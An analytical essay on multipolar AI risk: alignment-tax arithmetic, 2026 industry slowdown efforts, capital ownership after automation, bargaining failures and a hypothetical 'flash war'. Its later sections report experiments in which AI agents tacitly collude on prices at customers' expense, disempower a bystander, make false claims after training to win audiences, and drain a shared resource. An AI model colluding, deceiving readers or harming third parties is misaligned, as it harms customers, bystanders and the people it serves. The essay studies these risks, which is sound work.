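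He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, when rioters destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on its use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, and he thinks they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

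Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who would include company owners and workers whose living depends on the AI industry, and people who had lost jobs or independence because of AI. The conflict could begin well before AI can do everyone's work, because people act on what they expect, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He calls a social upheaval set off by the expected arrival of extremely advanced AI a "social singularity".

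The argument that people warned of the danger would act together is a good objection to any forecast in which most people lose power quietly, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to keep that power. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and surveillance to make a revolt even harder. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers and governments still need people's work, though it could backfire if a frightened government automated its police sooner.

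Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States. That makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely, but the more careful countries might still have to relax their rules to keep up, as in version 1c of Critch's production web.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Some highly skilled workers organised in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

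On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

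Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping the rules to suit itself.

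At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

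Critch can claim that this looks like the bargaining failure he described in 2021, which he blamed partly on antitrust law. Rival companies now say publicly that they want a slower pace, and customers have sued them for saying it. The suit's claims are only allegations, and Altman's remark suggests the law does not prevent all cooperation. But even a weak case may make a company's lawyers cautious. The argument over how to measure ability resembles Krueger's problem of dividing the gains. Kaplan's objections are technical, but whichever measure the companies choose will help decide which of them has to stop first.

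Shulman and Davidson can claim that people responded early. Employees and the heads of rival companies asked for restraint before any catastrophe, and without a superhuman adviser warning them of one. Within about four months, they moved from a general appeal to draft rules and a proposed measure. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol more than a decade after scientists first warned about ozone-damaging chemicals, so the lack of a binding agreement by early December is only weak evidence that one is impossible.

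Critics who look for culpable people can point out that the companies kept competing while their leaders asked for limits. Asking for a law is much easier than stopping. But if one company's restraint would achieve little, supporting a common rule is one of the easy precautions that the negligence test requires of that company. Someone who thinks the danger is real might put more of the blame on officials who reject such a rule. Sacks could reply that the companies would benefit from rules that kept smaller rivals out, though the same rules might also reduce the danger.

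The adviser argument depends more on governments than on companies. Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither leader was in the position Shulman described, in which a trusted adviser predicts that both will die unless they act. Their talks are therefore better evidence of how governments respond to an uncertain danger than of how they would respond to a forecast they believed.

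## How much it costs to keep human interests under competition

If rival companies or countries never agree to slow down, people's prospects depend on how much each rival loses by looking after them. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned system, instead of a less aligned one, an alignment tax. A group that bears this tax only once falls behind and then keeps pace with its rivals, but one that bears it every year keeps falling further behind.

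In the table, a rival that ignores human interests grows by 12 per cent a year. Each figure is the ratio of the group's wealth to the rival's, as a percentage of its starting value.

| What the group gives up | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its wealth once, then grows at 12% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Grows at 10% every year | 84% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| Grows at 11.9% every year | 99% | 91% | 76% |

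If the group's wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than its rival's, the group loses little of its relative position in ten years but almost all of it in three hundred. Its wealth still grows nearly 14,000-fold in the first century. Its people would have less influence but far more money, unless the rival used its larger economy to outbid them for land or defeat them in a war.

### Christiano's savings example

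Critch thinks that groups with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to beat groups that also care about something else, such as people's relationships with their children. Christiano replied in 2021 that the first kind of group would win "very, very slowly". In his example, someone who saves 95 per cent of their income while others save 99 per cent on average loses about half their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

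The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, your wealth grows by 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900-fold, so your share falls to 69 per cent of its starting value. If your share instead shrinks to 95/99 of its previous value each time the economy doubles, it falls to 58 per cent of its starting value after the 13.3 doublings needed for 10,000-fold growth. Both figures support Christiano's point better than his own figure does.

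The example depends on the gap in savings being small. On the first assumption, someone who saved only half their income would end up with about 1 per cent of their starting share. The example also depends on everyone earning the same return. If a company that ignores human interests can act faster or find better investments, it can pull ahead of one that protects them, even if both save the same amount.

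Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that seizures in war matter even more. He thought the pressures Critch described were "too weak to do anything before the end of time", unless aligning individual systems turned out to be hard. Critch agreed that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run, but expected ignoring human values to give a much larger advantage while several groups are first developing powerful AI.

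### What it costs to support people

Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world output, and expects that share to fall as AI makes the economy larger. A cost that stays fixed while the economy grows works much like a one-time tax. Suppose a group has wealth of 100, which grows by 12 per cent a year, and spends 1 a year on its people. It ends up permanently about 8 per cent behind a rival that starts with the same wealth and spends nothing, because setting aside 8.3 at the start would have paid for the spending for ever. But if the group spends 1 per cent of its wealth every year, so that its people's living standards rise with the economy, it has 37 per cent of the rival's wealth after a century.

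The early years matter most. If the group had to spend 10 a year from the start, it would permanently lose 83 per cent, and if it had to spend more than 12, it would eventually run out of money. One commenter told Greenblatt that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take roughly all of current output. The commenter added that the land and energy one person needs could support AI systems doing much more valuable work.

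That second point suggests that the cost of supporting people might not stay fixed. In Duvenaud's story of the forest beside the city, competition for land ruins even the monkeys with investments. The economist Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimates that natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income. He thinks this share could stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Landowners would then be rich, while renters might struggle to afford food.

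The same commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A employs one person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000. Company B employs ten AI workers. If an AI worker does as much as a person, B produces 10 units to A's 6, and investors choose B. Greenblatt accepted that people might soon lose their jobs, but claimed that some humans could still control the AI and support everyone else cheaply. The commenter answered that, like Company A, a country that paid all its citizens an income might lose to one that spent only on power.

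Protecting the environment might also be only a small competitive disadvantage. Greenblatt guesses that industry willing to boil the oceans would get much less than a year ahead of industry that wasn't, depending on how quickly companies could build in space. Even in an economy that doubled every year, a full year's delay would halve a group's relative position only once.

### A one-time tax or a continuing one

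Greenblatt and Krueger disagree about how long the alignment tax lasts. Krueger proposed a model in which two groups compete and only the stronger one survives the week. Greenblatt changed it to make the tax easier to see. In the revised model, company A wants AI systems descended from its own to hold power, and company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

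If B already knows how to align its AI, that AI can seek power by the same methods as A's AI and let B's humans decide how to use resources in the long run. It also has to keep those humans alive, but this takes few resources, so B has almost a 50 per cent chance of winning.

If B doesn't know how to align its AI, it might stop for a month to work on the problem. It then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. Greenblatt supposes that the month's work succeeds half the time, so B's humans stay in control in one case out of six. That is a third of the earlier chance, but Greenblatt expects B to need to pause only once, because an AI system that was aligned well enough would try to keep humans in power and to align its successors.

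Krueger expects the cost to return because, even if perfectly aligned systems exist, it will be very expensive to establish that a particular system is one of them. He thinks companies willing to release whatever "seems aligned" will win. If each new generation of AI needs another month of checks, which B does and A skips, B's chance of still being ahead is one in three after the first generation, one in six after the second and zero after the third.

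The tax would also continue if alignment gets harder as AI's work becomes more complicated, as Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. But the checks might become cheaper if trustworthy AI could do them. Neither Greenblatt nor Krueger offers measurements that show which effect is larger.

An alignment tax that is low today could also rise suddenly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models competing lines of AI systems that can recover from breakdowns either with human help or on their own. Selection favours alignment while human help is valuable. But once investment in self-repair becomes productive enough, selection favours self-reliance, and the aligned share of the population drops abruptly to zero. The model takes the productivity of self-repair as given, so it doesn't predict when this would happen, but it does give a reason not to assume that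 alignment's current advantage will last.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with equally capable aligned AI could do anything an unaligned AI could do to gain influence. They should therefore keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Christiano allows for exceptions. For example, if unaligned AI had 1 per cent of the world's resources and used them all to influence the future, while people used only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss and thinks the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

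Christiano raised the same point about Critch's story of two cultures, A and B. In the story, A contains a business-minded group called A', and B lets a similar group develop to keep up with it. Christiano asked why A' would grow faster. People who care about human flourishing can also save and invest, so wanting power for its own sake gives A' no obvious advantage.

Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence is often to invest in A' or copy it. By doing so, B steals the strategy but also spreads organisations that care only about power. These organisations could cooperate because they want the same thing, and A' would have a reason to hide its intentions from B. Critch also relied on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. Christiano replied that he could see why A' would have an advantage once others were copying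 it, but not how it first gained one. He also thought Dai's suggestion fitted poorly with a story about companies competing for profit.

The size of the advantage matters too. If A' starts with 1 per cent of A's wealth and grows by 12 per cent a year while the rest of A grows by 10 per cent, it will take about 255 years to hold half of A's wealth. If AI raised the two growth rates to 150 and 100 per cent, it would take about 21 years. Critch's story is therefore more plausible in an economy that grows very fast, or one in which people copy A' deliberately.

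Strategy-stealing has other limits. Greenblatt says people must also be able to survive physical attacks, including those with biological weapons. Davidson imagines a vote on how to use the resources of space. A minority with loyal AI could keep its share of the world's wealth and still lose the vote, because it can't copy the majority's strategy of outvoting the other side.

### Who would own the capital

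People who no longer work can keep their share only if they own something that grows. Davidson expects some of them to own capital and have superhuman AI invest it. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If they earn wages, companies can build more computers and run more copies until competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running the systems. If AI wages stay higher than that, governments can tax more than half of them. He also sees no competitive reason for AI to own capital, since an owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and keep the proceeds.

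Kulveit disagreed in a comment on Trammell's essay, predicting that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. He cited *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which he summarized as arguing that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that investors can't simply buy a little of everything because they lack information, and that AI systems will have the information first. Davidson had already answered a similar point by comparing AI investors to venture capitalists, who invest other people's money. He thought only serious misalignment would make this arrangement fail.

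His answer deals with the lack of information, but many of the best investments are in private companies, and an adviser can't buy shares that the law keeps its client from buying. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's post asked why this would favour AI, since the law would probably exclude most AI systems too. The reply was that the few systems inside successful companies could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. The participant saw no reason why humans with the same access and help from AI couldn't expand just as fast. If the participant is right, the restrictions favour insiders, whether human or AI.

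Owners also depend on the state to enforce their rights, and the state may have less reason to protect people once it no longer needs their work. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger on how wealth would grow than on whether people could keep it.

AI-run companies are a more direct route to AI ownership. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 legal paper, proposes corporations run by AI systems and considers the objection that AI could come to control a large part of the economy. It also describes why a human owner might choose to give up some control. If the company is doing well, the owner might pay its AI systems a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. This could be the competitive pressure that Davidson couldn't find. But it works only on systems that have their own goals, and a loyal system would do the work without a salary.

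An AI-run company with no human owners could reinvest everything it earned. That alone would not let it outgrow human-owned companies, because their shareholders can reinvest their dividends too. Any advantage from reinvesting would depend on how much those shareholders spent on themselves, as in Christiano's savings example.

### Economic models of income after automation

In most recent economic models, work would provide a vanishing share of income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of output approaches zero. People might still have jobs, but if $1,000 of computing power could do a year of someone's work, that person could expect to earn about $1,000 a year.

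The economy might not need workers' savings either. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat AI as "artificial labour", which does people's work but which someone can own and accumulate like machinery. They ask when the income from machinery and artificial labour produces enough savings to pay for further automation. Suppose machinery earns 40 a year, artificial labour earns 10, their owners save 40 per cent of that income, and further automation costs 25. The owners save 20, so workers' savings have to cover the other 5. If artificial labour later earns 30, the owners save 28 and no longer need workers' savings.

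Edhan and Hellman assume a fixed savings rate for each kind of income. They find that automation can become self-financing even if the next step lowers total output, provided that step shifts enough income to the owners. Workers' pay may rise or fall meanwhile, depending on how easily AI can replace them. The model separates the financing of automation from human wages but doesn't determine whether people or AI-run companies would own the artificial labour.

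Trammell assumes that people do, that machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Most people would start at a disadvantage under these conditions. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of household-held public shares, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Private companies, which are closed to most investors, have grown from 8 to 19 per cent of US corporate capital since 2000.

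The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns. Without redistribution, Trammell expects almost everything to end up with those who were richest at the start, saved the most and took suitable risks. This is compatible with Christiano's view that high savers win slowly, because Trammell is predicting the eventual outcome, not how soon it arrives. Higher returns for the rich would speed up the process.

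Taxes could change the result. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI services, such as a charge on each unit of text a model processes, could reduce inequality at first but would soon lose its effect, because the share of income going to AI software shrinks towards zero as nearly all income goes to physical capital. A tax on capital would keep working and could pay everyone a basic income, but the payments would have to rise with total capital income for people to keep their share.

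A country that made such payments would bear a continuing cost, and owners could move their money elsewhere. Trammell points out that they need only redirect new investment. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, a low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much capital as a high-tax country that started with the same amount. At 100 per cent, it would take at most a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow all the others combined and become strong enough to ignore their sanctions. Trammell therefore thinks an effective capital tax would need international agreement, and has only a "tenuous hope" that AI would make one easier to monitor and enforce.

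## Whether AI agents serving rivals can cooperate

Rivals would find it easier to agree on a slowdown or a tax if their own AI systems could negotiate and enforce the agreement. Vanessa Kosoy argued in 2021 that AI systems might be able to do this. People who had solved single-single alignment, the problem of aligning one AI system with one person, could ask their systems to work out how to cooperate, even if the first systems were bad at cooperating. The problem of many systems serving many people might then reduce to single-single alignment. Kosoy thought this reduction was plausible but said it needed more research.

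She added that a system has a reason to make itself more cooperative if it sees even a small chance that the others will do the same. In the ten-firm game, every firm cuts its oversight and gets minus 7, although each would get 0 if they all held back. Suppose one firm's AI rewrites itself to hold back if the other nine systems have made the same change, and to cut otherwise. The firm gets 0 if they all have, and if any hasn't, it gets the same minus 7 it would have got anyway. The change is therefore worth making however unlikely agreement is, as long as making it doesn't itself lower the firm's payoff and each system can check what the others are running. Without that check, a firm could show its rivals one program and run another. If the others then held back, it would get 2 and they would get minus 1 each.

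Carl Shulman similarly doubted that technical research on how AI systems learn to interact would help much, because aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, claims that a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems is a distinct existential risk, that aligning the systems does not sufficiently address it, and that people cannot safely delegate the problem to the systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the article, works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale and considers more cooperative AI one of the most promising ways to do so.

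Torges thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. This could be true because rival developers might all accept the same rule for settling disputes before anyone knows whose system will be strongest. If a loyal system negotiated once it was known to be the strongest, it would seek a rule that favours its owner. Two systems might also each have committed, before they met, to accepting no less than 70 per cent of any joint gain. Greater intelligence would not help them agree if neither could withdraw its commitment.

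### Why well-informed rivals still fight

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Two standard explanations for why they may still fight are private information and promises that nobody can enforce.

Suppose countries A and B are disputing something worth 100, and a war would cost each 20. A's army is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. A knows which, while B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's army is strong. A can expect 60 from a war if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak.

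B makes a single offer. If it offers 60, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, but a strong A fights and B's expected payoff is zero. The low offer is worth 56 to B on average, so a loyal adviser recommends it and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war. A strong A could announce its strength, but a weak A would make the same announcement. To prove its strength, a strong A might have to show B where its weapons are.

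Promises can fail even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A's AI is improving so fast that in a year A would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. B can expect 30 from a war today. If B waits a year, it can expect minus 10 from a war, so A could demand everything. A would be willing to promise B 40 next year, because A would keep 60 and can expect only 30 from a war today. But nothing will make A keep that promise once it is stronger, so B attacks now. Rapid progress in AI could make such shifts in power larger and more frequent.

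Loyal AI might help in both cases. A program that both sides trusted could inspect A's army and report only its chance of winning, and A could hand next year's decision to a system that cannot break the promise. But each country would have to let its rival verify some of its most secret software. Kosoy's argument is therefore more convincing for companies that already accept outside auditors than for armies.

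These examples also depend on the war being survivable. If each side lost 1,000 by fighting, even a strong A would accept any offer, and B would accept a bad deal next year rather than attack now. For well-informed rivals to fight a war that kills everyone, something else has to go wrong, such as a false alarm or a threat that nobody can call off in time.

### The flash war

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a flash war, in which two countries deter each other with threats of annihilation until a false alarm sets off the war. Critch points out that a slower war would give people more chances to make peace, though it might still kill everyone. He imagines a world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots until nobody is left on either side.

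A participant in the 2021 discussion described a version in which nothing malfunctions. Leaders hand over most military decisions to AI systems that are mostly loyal but much worse at bargaining than the leaders believe. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation, tell their leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe. Neither side is sure how far the other will go, and a crisis triggers the commitments. The fighting then moves too fast for the leaders to stop it, or they decide their best chance is to leave the systems in charge.

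Shulman replied that if AI were powerful enough for leaders to let it launch nuclear weapons without their direction, he would expect it "to not be awful at forecasting that risk". The other participant answered that leaders might overestimate its competence because it did well in other fields. Competition might also push them to use it before investigating it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. If leaders could judge the system correctly, that might be only because researchers had already spent years studying cooperation between AI systems, using simulated crises and tools that reveal how one system reasons about another.

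That last point is a good reply to Kosoy as well as to Shulman, because people may need some of this research before they can tell whether delegation is safe. They can't rely on the system's record of predicting nuclear war, because nuclear war is so rare. Suppose a system puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 per cent a year when it is really 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without one would be about 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if the system were right, so a peaceful decade would hardly reveal the mistake. Leaders would have to judge the system by its forecasts of more common events and hope that the same skill applied to war.

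The revised story is a possible counterexample to the claim that every structural catastrophe involves a misaligned system or a culpable principal. A critic could still call the leaders negligent for giving an untested system control of nuclear weapons. That charge would be weaker if the leaders had tested the system as well as anyone knew how.

### An assistant that harms a bystander

Experiments with today's AI agents can show whether loyal agents do harm, but not whether much more capable agents would fail to foresee a catastrophe. The harms in these experiments are small, such as a blocked path on a grid or a higher price in a simulated shop.

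In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed three computer programs on a five-by-five grid: a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and boxes could block their way. The team trained the assistant to help only the user. They measured how much the bystander's moves affected its situation three steps later, and counted the bystander as disempowered if this influence was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

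Yang and colleagues tested 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. How often the assistant disempowered the bystander depended on its abilities and on how the team had defined helping. The highest and lowest rates both came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts when it tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it, but in 27 per cent when it tried to give the user as much influence as possible over what happened next. The team suggests that the assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other version already accounted for them.

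Sometimes the assistant did harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never had a goal there. An assistant that acted at random would sometimes have moved the box. The measure therefore counts failing to free the bystander as well as actively obstructing them, which makes the higher percentages less alarming.

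The assistant was serving its user and had no rival, so neither disloyalty nor competition caused the harm. The team also trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's influence equally. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence 52 per cent of the time, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Competition might therefore make the problem harder to fix, because a company that sold the new assistant might lose customers to one that didn't.

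### Agents that cooperate at customers' expense

Agents working for rivals sometimes cooperate without anyone asking them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market with two firms, each with a pricing agent based on the language model GPT-4. They instructed each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and did not suggest that it collude. The agents set prices for 300 rounds and could see each other's prices but could not communicate.

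The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and in both cases prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The first set mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The second repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and it led to higher prices than the first and to joint profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 they repeated the second version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Each unit cost a firm 1 to make, and the agents charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

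The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They tended to answer a rival's price cut with one of their own. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged slightly more. Similarly, the threat of retaliation could stop the ten firms from cutting their oversight if they played their game repeatedly.

The agents served their firms but harmed customers by competing too little. No agent had to disobey its owner, and the owners need not have intended any harm. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion if it helped them set prices, it said no.

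This gives some support to Kosoy's argument, because the agents found a way to cooperate that benefited both owners. But it also shows that people without an agent can lose when other people's agents cooperate. The arrangement was also fragile. When one firm used the profit-focused instructions and the other used those that mentioned lower prices, the second firm charged less and earned more.

Real markets show a similar pattern. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Economic theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Cooperation between two pricing agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents in Critch's production web, which includes almost every company, could agree to slow down.

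### Training that rewards agents for winning an audience

Competition can also change what an agent does for its own principal. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the more popular message, then used another AI model to check the trained model's writing for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

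Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. The largest increase was in false information in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 189 per cent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. False claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9 to at most 1.4 per cent. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular even though false information in them fell from 7.8 per cent to as little as 5.5 per cent.

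The trained models were better at selling. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models also broke their instruction to be truthful, and their false claims harmed the people who read them. The pressure to win an audience produced misalignment here, which fits David Krueger's view that competition can be why people end up with misaligned AI. The evidence about competition between companies is less direct, because each model learned by comparing two of its own messages. A monopolist that trained a model on what its customers liked might get the same result.

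### Agents that share a resource

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Critch's story of companies using up the world's oxygen. Four copies of a language model each managed the electricity of one user, who had a private battery and access to a limited, shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own user's electricity running throughout the experiment. They warned the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not tell them to preserve it. The agents could not communicate or see how much the others took.

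Together the four users needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could refill by at least that much, all three models in the study kept it at a healthy level on average. When the researchers lowered the maximum refill to about 9.2 kilowatt-hours, the agents took too much. The average reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the users later needed more outside power. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand or putting more energy into the reserve.

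The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested users would have done. Users who valued each round 5 per cent less than the one before would have preserved the reserve, while those who valued each round 10 per cent less would have drained the reserve when it refilled too slowly. Self-interested users who were patient enough would therefore have prevented the harm, unlike in the ten-firm game, where a firm does best by cutting its oversight whatever the others do.

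The agents seem to have been trying to serve their users, but they served them badly over the full 24 rounds, since those same users suffered the shortage. Competition for the reserve did harm without giving any agent a disloyal goal, but only because the agents gave too little weight to the future. Shulman could reasonably expect more capable agents to avoid this mistake. But the result also makes it easier to believe the revised flash war, in which loyal systems with poor judgement ruin the people they serve.

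Other agents have cooperated even when they had no reason to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120 units, there is a known risk that a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units.

When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models gave about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every level of risk above zero. This is sensible at a 90 per cent risk, because each player keeps 20 but could expect only 4 if nobody gave anything. It is wasteful at a 10 per cent risk, because players who gave nothing could each expect 36. Four of the five models gave something even when there was no risk. The models cooperated well enough to prevent the catastrophe,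 but served their own side badly when a catastrophe was unlikely.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since they said the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. However, replacing "must" and similar phrases with neutral wording did not change the pattern on its own. When the researchers also told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little when the risk was low and a full share when it was high.

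Cooperation was less reliable when different models played together. If six players each give 2 in every round, the fund reaches exactly its target of 120. If one of them gives nothing in the last round, the fund ends at 118 and everyone's savings are at risk. When that risk is 90 per cent, the player who gave nothing keeps 2 more units, but its expected result falls from 20 to 2.2. Huynh and colleagues found that one model giving too little in the last round often made a group miss the target, although groups that had already given more than they needed to could still reach it.

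Competition between models can make this worse. Unless failure makes catastrophe certain, the player who gives least can expect to end up with more than anyone else in its group. People who compare agents within one group may therefore copy the one that gives least. In a simulated population of six agents, such copying favoured the model that gave least, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30, where agents met in random groups, copying favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

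The mixed groups support Torges's concern on a small scale, because a model that cooperates well with copies of itself may fail to cooperate with a model from another company. He says developers who want to prevent conflict could build separate but compatible systems, or build one system together. To him, a joint system seems better from an altruistic point of view, but he sees at least weak reasons for developers to prefer their own. If they do, they could test their systems together before release, while people can still fix any problems.
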